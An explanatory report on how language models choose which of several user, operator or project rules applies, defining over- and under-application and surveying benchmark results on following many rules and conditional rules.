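# How language models choose which of several user rules applies

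## What does it mean for a rule to apply, and how is the choice scored?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write each answer from the text in their context, including the user's latest message, the conversation so far, and often other material that the user never sees. A *rule* is any standing instruction, preference or policy clause in that context. For example, a user may save a preference for short answers, a company may tell its support bot never to promise delivery dates, or a programming team may keep a file of conventions beside its code.

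Most rules concern only some requests, so a model must work out which ones apply before it can follow them. People do this routinely. A clerk who knows that payments above £5,000 need two signatures doesn't seek them when buying a stapler. When a model chooses the wrong rule, the result can look like carelessness or disobedience, so we need fairly exact terms to tell these failures apart.

Rules can reach a model in several ways. The user can type one into a message, or the operator of a product can put rules in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks conflicting messages in this order: system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from the firm that built the application, and user messages. Rules can also come from saved memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*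 lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources that can shape a reply. Coding tools read rules from project files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, loads a project's main CLAUDE.md file at the start of every session, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises teams to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines. A retrieval system can also search a long policy document and paste the passages most likely to be relevant into the context.

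Ordinary software sometimes makes part of the choice by controlling which rules enter the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a Claude Code rule with a file pattern such as `src/api/**` stays out of the context until the model reads a matching file. Cursor's *Rules* lists four settings for the Cursor code editor: include the rule in every session, include it when a matching file is in context, include it when the user names it, or let the model judge from a short description whether the rule is relevant. The model makes the choice itself under the last setting, and also whenever all the rules are in the context together.

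### Conditions, scope and exceptions

Suppose a user who runs a small shop has saved five rules:

1. British spelling always.
2. Code only when I paste code.
3. Formal tone to clients.
4. Give the order number when a refund is mentioned.
5. No bullet points in emails unless there are more than three items.

The user then types: "Draft an email to my client about the refund for order 418."

Rule 1 is an *always-on rule*, which governs every input. The rest are *conditional rules*, which take effect only when some *condition* holds. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) define a rule *r* as applying to an input *x* if cond(*r*), the condition of *r*, holds for *x*. A rule's *scope* is the set of inputs it is meant to govern. *Test, then Route* (2026) splits a conditional rule into a test on the input and two branches, one action if the input passes and another if it fails, as in "If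 the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support." Rule 4 has the same structure, but its second branch is empty, so it requires nothing when nobody mentions a refund.

The recipient is a client and the subject is a refund, so rules 3 and 4 apply. Rule 2 is ambiguous. It could mean "when I paste code, reply with code and nothing else", or it could mean "never give me code unless I have pasted some", which would apply here and forbid code in the reply. This report uses the first reading. The user pasted no code, so rule 2 does not apply and is a *distractor rule* in the *rule pool*, which contains every rule the model can see, applicable or not. Test designers have to settle ambiguities like this before anyone can mark an answer wrong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a test of stored preferences, kept only cases that its annotators could label clearly.

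Rule 5 contains an *exception*, which removes some cases from a rule's scope. The rule bans bullet points in emails, except emails with more than three items. An email about one refund has one item, so the exception does not apply and the ban holds. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) set default professional rules against their documented exceptions, such as the one in medical guidance that lets a clinician withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. They call it *under-triggering* when a model follows the default although the exception holds, and *over-triggering* when it invokes an exception whose conditions are unmet. Under-triggering an exception means over-applying the default rule, as when a model refuses to use bullet points in an email listing six items.

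Many rules have conditions that the user never writes down. A user who saves "keep it playful" doesn't mention letters of condolence, but nobody would think the rule covers them. A rule also doesn't apply just because it shares a topic with the text. Sun and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". A search by similarity of meaning retrieves guidance on how to describe political movements, because the topic matches. But the rule that governs the sentence is about whether Wikipedia may assert disputed characterisations in its own voice, and it shares very few words with the sentence.

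OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses the word "applicable" differently. It has the model gather every candidate instruction and then discard those that are "not applicable", which there means instructions that clash with a higher authority, that a later message has superseded, or that look like mistakes. A rule can pass all of these checks and still be irrelevant to the request, as Rule 2 is.

### Four drafts of one email

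So rules 1, 3, 4 and 5 apply and rule 2 does not. A draft that gets all five right might run:

> Dear Ms Shah, I am writing to confirm that we have authorised the refund for order 418. The money should reach your account within five working days. Yours sincerely, Tom Reed

*Over-application* means following a rule on an input outside its scope. Rule 2 is the only candidate here, and a model that over-applied it would return a script and nothing else:

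> `send_email(to="client", subject="Refund for order 418", body="Dear Ms Shah, ...")`

*Under-application* means failing to follow a rule on an input inside its scope. In the next draft the tone and the spelling are right and the order number has gone:

> Dear Ms Shah, I am writing to confirm that we have authorised your refund. The money should reach your account within five working days. Yours sincerely, Tom Reed

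*Blending* is harder to pin down. It covers any output that a mixture of rules has shaped, or that bears the mark of a rule which should have had no influence on that part of it:

> Dear Ms Shah, I am writing to confirm the following: `order_id = 418; refund = "authorised"`. Yours sincerely, Tom Reed

Most of this draft is not code, so it doesn't follow rule 2, but the rule has clearly influenced it. The draft therefore passes if only following rule 2 counts as a failure, but fails if any trace of the rule does.

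### Noticing, deciding, carrying out

To get from five saved rules to a good email, the model has to notice each rule, decide whether it applies, and carry out the ones that do. These terms name stages in the work and imply nothing about experience in the model. The draft without the order number could come from a failure at any stage, and Ms Shah would get the same email in each case. Perhaps the memory software never loaded rule 4, or the rule had no effect among so much other text. Perhaps the model took "when a refund is mentioned" to mean a mention by the client, and so didn't apply the rule. Or perhaps it treated the rule as applicable but left the number for a subject line that it never wrote.

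The script is just as ambiguous. The model may have picked up "code only" and missed the rest of the sentence. It may have had the whole rule and misjudged the condition, or judged the condition correctly and produced code anyway. These failures need different remedies, so loading a rule more reliably doesn't help a model that already has the rule but misjudges when to use it.

Experimenters separate the stages by asking models for more than the finished text. Yoon and colleagues checked that their models could recall the stored preferences, which tests noticing. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, had models label each preference Apply or Suppress before writing, then compared the label with the correct answer and the reply with the label. The model has failed to choose correctly if its reply follows a wrong label, and failed to carry out its choice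 if its reply contradicts a correct one. Their three stages, knowing, deciding and generating, don't exactly match the stages above. They use "knowing" to mean that a simple classifier can recover the correct label from the model's internal activity, which is different from the model noticing the rule.

A good output is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model chose the right rule. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave 12 models professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security, and the recommended actions scored 95.9% on average for appropriateness. The share of answers that justified the action using the correct professional framework ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models. As they note, a stated justification doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Still, many answers recommended an appropriate action without naming the rule that supports it.

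### Counting the outcomes

For each rule and input, the model can correctly apply the rule, fail to apply it when it should, apply it when it shouldn't, or correctly not apply it. Jang and colleagues call these outcomes hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise.

The refund email gives only five pairings, and only one of them involves a rule that does not apply. Three more requests under the same rules make the count more informative. In the first, the user pastes a broken function and asks for a fix. In the second, the user asks for a text message to a sister. In the third, the user asks for an email to a colleague listing six things to pack.

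| Rule | Refund email | Pasted function | Text to sister | Six-item email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. British spelling | applies | applies | applies | applies |
| 2. Code only | no | applies | no | no |
| 3. Formal to clients | applies | no | no | no |
| 4. Order number | applies | no | no | no |
| 5. No bullet points | applies | no | no | no |

That makes 20 pairings, 8 in which the rule applies and 12 in which it does not. Imagine a model with this record:

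| | Model followed the rule | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies (8) | 6 rightly applied | 2 missed |
| Rule does not apply (12) | 3 wrongly applied | 9 rightly left alone |

Yoon and colleagues name the two rates that matter most. The *appropriate application rate* is the share of rules the model applies among those it should apply, here 6 of 8, or 75%. The *misapplication rate* is the share it applies among those it should suppress, here 3 of 12, or 25%. A good model has a high appropriate application rate and a low misapplication rate. If both are low, the model is neglecting its rules, and if both are high, it is applying them with little regard to the case.

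*Rule recall* is the share of the needed rules that the model uses or cites. In this example it equals the appropriate application rate, 75%, but the two differ when a study counts the rules that a model cites by number and ignores whether the answer obeys them. *Rule precision* is the share of the rules the model used that belonged there, in this case 6 of 9, or 67%. Studies differ in how they decide whether a rule belonged. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) count a cited rule only if the model also applied it correctly, so a relevant rule applied incorrectly lowers precision.

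Precision also depends heavily on the number of distractors in the pool. If a model with the same two rates, 75% and 25%, is given 200 rules of which 4 apply, it correctly applies 3 and wrongly applies 49 of the other 196. Its precision drops from 67% to about 6%, even though it distinguishes the two kinds of rule as well as before.

### Sensitivity and bias

A model that applies every rule to every request has 100% recall on the 20 pairings, but its misapplication rate is also 100%. Its precision is 40%, because a rule applies in only 8 of the 20 pairings. A model that ignores all its rules scores 0% on both recall and misapplication, and one that tosses a coin for each rule scores about 50% on both. Although the three models behave very differently, none of them distinguishes rules that apply from rules that don't.

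*Sensitivity* is how well a model distinguishes applicable rules from inapplicable ones. *Apply bias* is its general tendency to apply rules, whether or not they fit. Measuring the two independently requires a graded score for each rule instead of a yes or no. Jang and colleagues calculate this score at the point where the model labels a rule, by subtracting the log probability of "Suppress" from the log probability of "Apply". A positive score means that "Apply" is the more likely label.

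The usual summary of sensitivity is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that an applicable rule, picked at random, scores above an inapplicable one picked at random, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ) + ½ P(*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of an applicable rule and *s*ⱼ is the score of an inapplicable one. A value of 1 means every applicable rule outranks every inapplicable one, and guessing gives 0.5.

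For the request with the pasted function, rules 1 and 2 apply and rules 3, 4 and 5 do not. Suppose rules 1 and 2 score 2.0 and 0.5, and rules 3, 4 and 5 score −1.0, −2.0 and 1.0. Of the six possible pairs of an applicable and an inapplicable rule, the applicable rule scores higher in five; the exception is rule 2 paired with rule 5. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. With the cut-off at zero, the model correctly applies rules 1 and 2 but wrongly applies rule 5.

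Adding 3 to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83, but all five scores are now above zero and the model applies every rule. It now misapplies all three of the rules that don't apply to this request, instead of one of the three, and that increase is entirely due to bias. Subtracting 3 would undo the increase, but no shift of the scores can fix the original error without causing another, because any cut-off that excludes rule 5 also excludes rule 2. The original error is therefore one of sensitivity. Researchers who see only finished text don't have these scores and have to infer what they can from the two rates together.

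### Who marks the answer

Each output must still be checked against the rule. A short program can check rule 4 by looking for "418". No simple program can check rule 3, because searching for particular characters can't establish whether an email is formal, and people would take a long time to read thousands of emails. Many studies therefore use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge receives the output, the rule and some marking instructions, and returns a verdict.

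Scoring methods vary widely. In the study by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 breaks each preference into yes-or-no questions, then scores the response from 1 to 10, once on the preferences that belonged in it and once on those that did not. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use three judges and take the middle label. All three judges are also among the models being tested, but they are not given the name of the model that wrote each answer. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how it checks the scoring instructions. Staff write sample responses, people label each one compliant or not, and the instructions must produce the same labels.

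A judge's mistakes distort the reported rates. Yoon and colleagues compared their judge with human markers on 300 outputs, and the two agreed on 88.67%, disagreeing on 34. If a judge wrongly detected a rule in one out of ten outputs where the model had not applied it, it would report a misapplication rate of 10% for a faultless model. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to a difference between the models.

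### Tests in which every rule applies

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark designed at Google partly in response to concerns about judges. It has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The team removed illogical prompts, since randomly combined instructions can contradict one another. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions, and followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts, though these figures are now only of historical interest.

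Every instruction in an IFEval prompt applies to the response, so the bottom row of the table, for rules that don't apply, is empty. The misapplication rate would have a denominator of zero, and precision would be 100% for any model that followed at least one instruction. A model that applied every rule it was given, whether or not the rule fit, would not be penalized. IFEval measures how well a model carries out instructions, as Zhou and colleagues intended, but it can't measure how well a model chooses which ones apply.

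A test of the choice needs inputs outside each rule's scope as well as inside it. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) distinguish "And", where the output must satisfy all the constraints, from "Selection", where a condition determines which branch to follow. They list IFEval as covering only "And". One of their Selection examples asks for an introduction to the *Mona Lisa*, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A single item like this proves little, because a model that always took the last branch would get it right. They therefore rewrote the conditions to produce several versions of an instruction, with each branch correct equally often. For example, changing "an animal" to "a person" makes English the correct choice.

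## How does performance fall as the number of rules grows?

A model may miss a rule because it has too many to follow. Before attributing a miss to poor judgement about when the rule applies, we need to know how often models miss rules that plainly apply, and how quickly misses increase as the list grows. Several experiments vary the number of rules and keep the rest of the task as constant as possible. Their main results seem to conflict, since models handle hundreds of rules in one test but break down at about six in another.

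### Hundreds of keywords

The longest lists of rules come from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. The model must write a business report, and each rule names one word that the report has to contain. A program searches for the exact word, so "customers" doesn't satisfy a rule that asks for "customer". The team tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 rules. With 500 rules, the best model included 68% of the words.

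*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises three patterns of decline. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, made almost no errors up to a threshold, then deteriorated quickly and erratically. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, so their steepest losses came early. When there were many rules, most of the errors were omissions.

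In IFScale, adding rules also makes the report harder to write, as Kutomanov points out, no matter how well the model keeps track of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeated the request when a model merely listed the required words or wrote an incoherent report, so the model has to fit every word into one coherent document.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as they had before, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 rules and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. At 5,000 rules, Claude Opus 4.7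 missed about half, while GPT-5.5 still included 99%, despite a dip at 4,000.

At the highest rule counts, the models failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output limit on internal reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped with a note that a coherent report couldn't include so many terms. The samples were small, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total, but a rise from 68% to about 100% at 500 rules is too large to be noise.

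### Six rules at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time. She drew the rules from 36 types, all checkable by a program, and rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy. In a typical prompt with four rules, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The essay passes only if it obeys all four rules.

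The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did best, but its pass rate fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six, and 12 models did so at three or fewer. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of the individual rules overall but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers.

Both tests used GPT-5.5, so the contrast between the results for 5,000 rules and for seven can't be due to a difference between models. Much of it comes from the scoring. Arize gives credit for each keyword separately, so a report with 99% of 5,000 keywords scores 99%. The same report would fail under Vasileva's standard because it lacks 50 keywords.

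Some rules are also harder to follow than others. A model can satisfy a keyword rule with one word anywhere in the report, whereas a ban on a letter or an exact paragraph count constrains the whole text. Across all the rule counts Vasileva tested, models included the required words 80% of the time but produced the right number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. With each added rule, rules about structure lost twice as much of their starting success rate as rules about particular words.

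### The independence formula

A simple formula connects the two ways of scoring. Suppose that failures are independent, meaning that breaking one rule makes a model neither more nor less likely to break another. If the model follows each rule with probability *p*, it follows all *n* of them with probability

P(all *n* followed) = *p*ⁿ

A model that follows each rule independently 95% of the time will follow all of them 60% of the time when there are ten rules and 36% when there are twenty. To have an even chance of following all of 500 rules, it would need to follow each one about 99.86% of the time.

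Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this formula in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their ManyIFEval benchmark pairs each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval with one to ten rules, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. The task stays the same as rules are added, the rules never contradict one another, and a program checks whether each rule was followed. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

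The table shows the formula's two predictions for four of these models. One uses the success rate when a rule appears alone, and the other uses the average success rate per rule when ten appear together.

| Model | One rule alone | Each of ten rules | All ten, predicted from one alone | All ten, predicted from each of ten | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
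| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 14% | 4% | 2% |

Predictions based on success rates for single rules are much too high. Harada and colleagues also found this when they did the calculation more carefully, multiplying the separate success rates of the particular rules in each prompt. Across six models, these predictions missed the actual figure for ten rules by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with only 2 points when each rule's success rate was measured alongside nine other rules.

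A longer list therefore makes the model somewhat less likely to follow each rule, and these small losses compound across the list. The formula accounts for the compounding but can't predict the loss for each rule, which experimenters have to measure at the list length they care about. Some of that loss may come from tension between rules, which Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found grows with the number of rules and is an important factor in the decline.

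### Where averages mislead

The formula is also inaccurate when *p* is an average over rules of very different difficulty. In StyleMBPP, the second benchmark from Harada and colleagues, models write short Python functions that must follow up to six style rules. With all six in force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules on average. The formula would predict that it followed all six 26% of the time, but it did so only 1% of the time.

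One rule accounted for most of the drop in performance. It limits each line to 79 characters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule but only 2% of the time alongside the other five. The model therefore couldn't satisfy all six more than 2% of the time. Another rule requires a software licence notice made up of long sentences, so the combination itself may be harder to satisfy. Kutomanov notes that we can't tell from these data whether the drop reflects a limit in the model or a harder task. GPT-4o satisfied all six rules 68% of the time.

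Averaging over models pushes the error in the opposite direction, making the estimate too low. In Vasileva's test with eight rules, a success rate of 41% per rule would imply that fewer than one answer in a thousand satisfied all eight, but 5.7% did. Strong models can produce this gap even if failures on different rules are unrelated. For example, if one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%. The first satisfies all eight rules in 17% of its answers and the second practically never does, so the average rate of satisfying all eight is about 8%.

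Vasileva also checked whether failures coincide. On a scale where 0 means that two rules fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together, the average over 601 pairs of rules was 0.067. The few high values came from rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. She also reports that models beat the independence prediction by 26 points with one rule and by about 1 point with twelve. The 26-point gap can't reflect a link between failures, because a single rule has no other rule to fail with. It probably arises because the prediction uses success rates averaged over all list lengths.

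### From 10 to 160 rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) applied the strict standard to much longer lists and newer models. Each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or forbade a particular word. A program checked 160 essays per model at each list length, and the table gives the share that obeyed every rule.

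| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual rules doesn't fully explain the drop. By the independence formula, Claude Sonnet 5's score at ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it should have satisfied all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%, even though the added rules were easier ones that concerned only single words. But the essay also had to fit more required words into a set length, so here again the task itself became harder as the list grew.

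Eliav also varied the format and placement of the rules. The same collapse occurred by 80 rules whether they were written as headings and bullets, plain lines, continuous prose or a table. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share of individual rules that models followed by up to 8.7 points. The move helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. When 40 or more rules came as prose or a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash, unlike the other models, often returned a fragment of what looked like internal checking and no essay.

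### How a judge model hides the decline

All these studies rely mainly on programs to check the rules. ManyIFEval shows that using a language model instead can overstate performance. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o mark a set of answers that their program had already scored. With five rules, the program found that 57.4% of answers satisfied all of them, while GPT-4o found that 81.5% did. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

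The inflation grew from 24 points to 44 as the list doubled. To be right that an answer follows every rule, a judge has to catch every breach, and each added rule gives it another chance to miss one. A study that relies on such a judge could therefore understate how steeply performance falls. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and worked without examples, so newer judges may well do better, but their accuracy needs checking on lists as long as those in the study.

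### One rule for one word

In the tests so far, every rule applies to the whole answer. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity*, from October 2026, instead uses rules that each concern a single word. The rule `lake -> stone` means that the model must replace every "lake" in a text with "stone". This is a simple conditional rule, because it takes effect only where its word occurs. At each word, the model has to find the one rule that matches, or leave the word unchanged if none does.

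The texts are meaningless strings of short nouns, ten to a line. In one of the smallest tasks, the rules are `james -> hang` and `reign -> steal`, and the text begins "reign cab reign luck cab", so the correct answer begins "steal cab steal luck cab". No rule's output triggers another rule, and the replacement words never occur in the original text, so a program can work out the right word for every position. Each occurrence of a word that needs replacing counts as one trial.

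Kutomanov ran 2,958 such tasks, for a total of 642,430 trials, on the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. With eight rules and a text made up of only eight different words, all of which needed replacing, the model got about half the replacements right. It got nearly all of them right when the text had 64 different words and the same number of rules, although the text was longer. A much smaller share of the words in that text needed replacing.

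To separate these influences, Kutomanov fitted a statistical model to the log-odds of a correct replacement, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a correct replacement. Doubling the number of rules lowers the log-odds by 0.43, which cuts the odds of success by about a third. Density, the share of distinct words in the text that need replacing, matters much more. Going from very sparse replacements to replacing every word lowers the log-odds by about 9. A rule's position in the list also matters. The log-odds were about the same for the first eight rules, but about one unit lower for rules 65 to 128.

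Kutomanov then combines these effects into an *instruction capacity*, the number of rules a model can handle while still getting a given share of replacements right. At 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity is about 37 to 38 rules, with a margin of error of five or six, when all other demands are as light as possible. It falls to about 18 to 19 when every word in the text needs replacing.

The calculation behind GPT-4o mini's capacity of 37 rules starts from the log-odds under the lightest load, 18.8, and subtracts an amount for every rule on the list until only about 5 remain, the level that corresponds to 95%. This doesn't mean that the model got 95% of replacements right with a list of 37 rules, because the log-odds of a single replacement don't include the deductions for every rule before it. By Kutomanov's fitted curves, the last rule on a list of 37 still has log-odds of about 16 under the lightest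 load, which means almost certain success. Kutomanov says explicitly that the capacity is not the point at which an individual replacement falls to 95%. The lightest load, in which only one word in sixteen needs replacing, is also impossible with 37 rules in a short text, because it would require at least 592 different words. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't give a safe length for a list of rules.

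Kutomanov sorts failures by how badly they damage the answer:

- A wrong word stands in an otherwise intact line.
- A word goes missing or an extra one appears, and the answer then recovers.
- The answer collapses, because its lines stop matching the text or it ends early.

About a third of the answers (995) collapsed. Every replacement after the collapse scores zero, and these make up about 180,000 trials, or 28% of the total. Longer texts and denser replacements made collapse more likely, but the number of rules made no difference at a given length and density. A good part of the lost accuracy therefore doesn't come from failure to find the right rule.

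The scoring doesn't count wrong-rule substitutions separately. Suppose the list contains `lake -> stone` and `field -> glass`, and the text contains "lake". If the model leaves "lake" unchanged, it has failed to apply the first rule. If it writes "glass", it has used the output of the second rule, which doesn't apply. Both answers put a wrong word in an otherwise intact line, and both score zero. The results therefore don't show how often GPT-4o mini failed to find a rule and how often it picked the wrong one.

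### Missed rules and misplaced rules

Longer lists of rules can explain much of models' failure to follow rules that apply. When all 40 rules applied, Eliav's models missed at least one in most essays, so a model that misses one of 40 rules has not necessarily misjudged whether it applied. An experiment that mixes applicable rules with distractors therefore needs a comparison that presents the same applicable rules without the distractors. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a failure to follow several rules at once for a failure to choose between them.

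The same evidence can't explain over-application. Every rule applies in IFScale, ManyIFEval, StyleMBPP and the tests by Vasileva and Eliav, as it does in IFEval. Kutomanov's task includes words that no rule covers, and a model could wrongly replace them. But the trials include only words that need replacing, so the capacity figures would not reveal those errors.

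## Do models follow a conditional rule only when its condition holds?

The main benchmarks for system prompts and agent instructions include conditional rules, such as rules that apply when the user says hello or when a configuration file changes. They mostly measure whether the model follows a rule when its condition holds, and provide much less evidence about whether it refrains from applying the rule otherwise.

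### Choosing a branch

The *Mona Lisa* item comes from ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark by Wen and colleagues. Of its 1,150 instructions, 350 are mainly about choosing between branches. There is always a correct branch, so the model has something to do whether or not the condition holds.

GPT-4 marks each answer by answering a list of yes-or-no questions, with help from programs on matters such as length. One question asks whether the model took the correct branch, and the questions about that branch's contents depend on it. The final result for a question *q* is

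r′(*q*) = r(*q*) ∧ r(*p*₁) ∧ r(*p*₂) ∧ …

Here r(*q*) is the answer to *q* taken alone, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the questions *q* depends on. If the answer to any of them is "no", *q* also counts as "no". Suppose the correct branch asks for an English description of at most 100 words. A model that takes the other branch and writes 80 words in Chinese fails the length question too.

The table gives the share of questions each model passed, for four of the 15 models. The "And" instructions contain no conditions. Instructions at deeper levels put one structure inside another, such as a condition inside a branch of another condition.

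| Model | And | Selection, one level | Selection, two levels | Selection, three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 88.1% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8% | 74.7% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5% | 66.1% | 56.1% | 47.5% |

All 15 models did worse on Selection than on And. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a model that makes a mistake in an And instruction usually fails one question, while a model that takes the wrong branch fails every question that depends on it. The Selection instructions are also more than twice as long on average.

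A stricter test groups the versions of an instruction that differ only in the condition, and a model passes a group only if it answers every version perfectly. When the conditions were nested, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups and the smaller models passed none. These figures understate how often the models chose the right branch, because a model also fails the whole group if it chooses the right branch but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

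Wen and colleagues suspect that irrelevant branches interfere even after a model has chosen correctly, which would be a form of blending. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose a branch and carry it out in separate turns of a conversation. Its scores fell at every depth, including from 47.5% to 41.1% at three or more levels, which they attribute to errors accumulating across turns.

These are old models, and even a small model can now easily make one simple choice between two labels. In *Test, then Route*, Gemma 3 4B solved such a rule with 98.4% accuracy. Rules in working products are longer, and models get many of them at once.

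### Conditions in real agent prompts

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected the system prompts of 50 agents, including Cursor and Manus, and paired them with user queries to make 707 instructions. An instruction averages 1,723 words and contains about 12 rules, which fall into three groups:

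- *Unconditional* rules are always-on rules, such as "Answer in Chinese".
- *Conditional* rules depend on the input, such as a rule to flag sensitive content, or on the model's own output, such as formatting rules that matter only if it uses Markdown.
- *Example-based* rules appear only as sample outputs, from which the model must infer the pattern.

The conditional group includes some rules with no "if" in the text. The instructions for extracting rules required adding a condition when a system prompt stated a rule without one but the rule was clearly meant for one kind of response.

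| Model | Unconditional | Conditional | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 84.5% |

Conditional rules had the lowest success rate of the three groups for all 15 models, ranging from 24.3% to 41.5%. Only about a tenth of the scored rules were conditional, a share calculated from the published averages.

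To find out why models failed, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken and deleted only the conditions from the prompts. For example, "If the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*" would become "Include the keyword *paper*." If the model now complied, they attributed the original failure to checking the condition. If it still failed, they attributed the failure to difficulty following the rule itself. Errors in checking the condition accounted for somewhat more than 30% of the failures.

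Most failures are therefore failures of execution, but the condition could still explain most of the gap between conditional and unconditional scores. o1-mini broke 62.5% of its conditional rules. If removing the conditions fixed 30% of those failures and caused no new ones, its score would rise from 37.5% to about 56%, close to its 59.8% on unconditional rules. This estimate is rough because removing a condition also makes the rule shorter and more direct, which may be enough to make a model comply.

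About a quarter of the instructions also contain rules about other rules, which Qi and colleagues call *meta constraints*. One type requires the model to follow only a particular rule out of several, another adds detail to an existing rule, and a third sets priorities. Models generally did worst on the first type. Qi and colleagues suggest that the selecting rule may seem to contradict the rules it excludes.

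### Conditions that arise during a conversation

In a conversation, a condition can hold in one turn and fail in the next. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a meeting assistant whose system prompt tells it to introduce itself whenever the user says hello, and to schedule technical meetings in the afternoon. In the paper's example of failure, the model offers Friday morning as one of two slots for a technical meeting. It also introduces itself at the first "Hello", but not at another "Hello" after a long chat.

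Qin and colleagues' benchmark has 500 system prompts, each with five user turns, and two or three of the prompt's rules apply in a typical turn. GPT-4o followed 87.1% of the relevant rules, and it followed all of them in 76.4% of turns. In conversations whose later turns build on earlier ones, it followed every relevant rule in the first turn in 84.8% of cases and in all five turns in 33.7%. The benchmark sorts rules by content, into categories such as format, style and role, so these results don't include a separate score for conditional rules.

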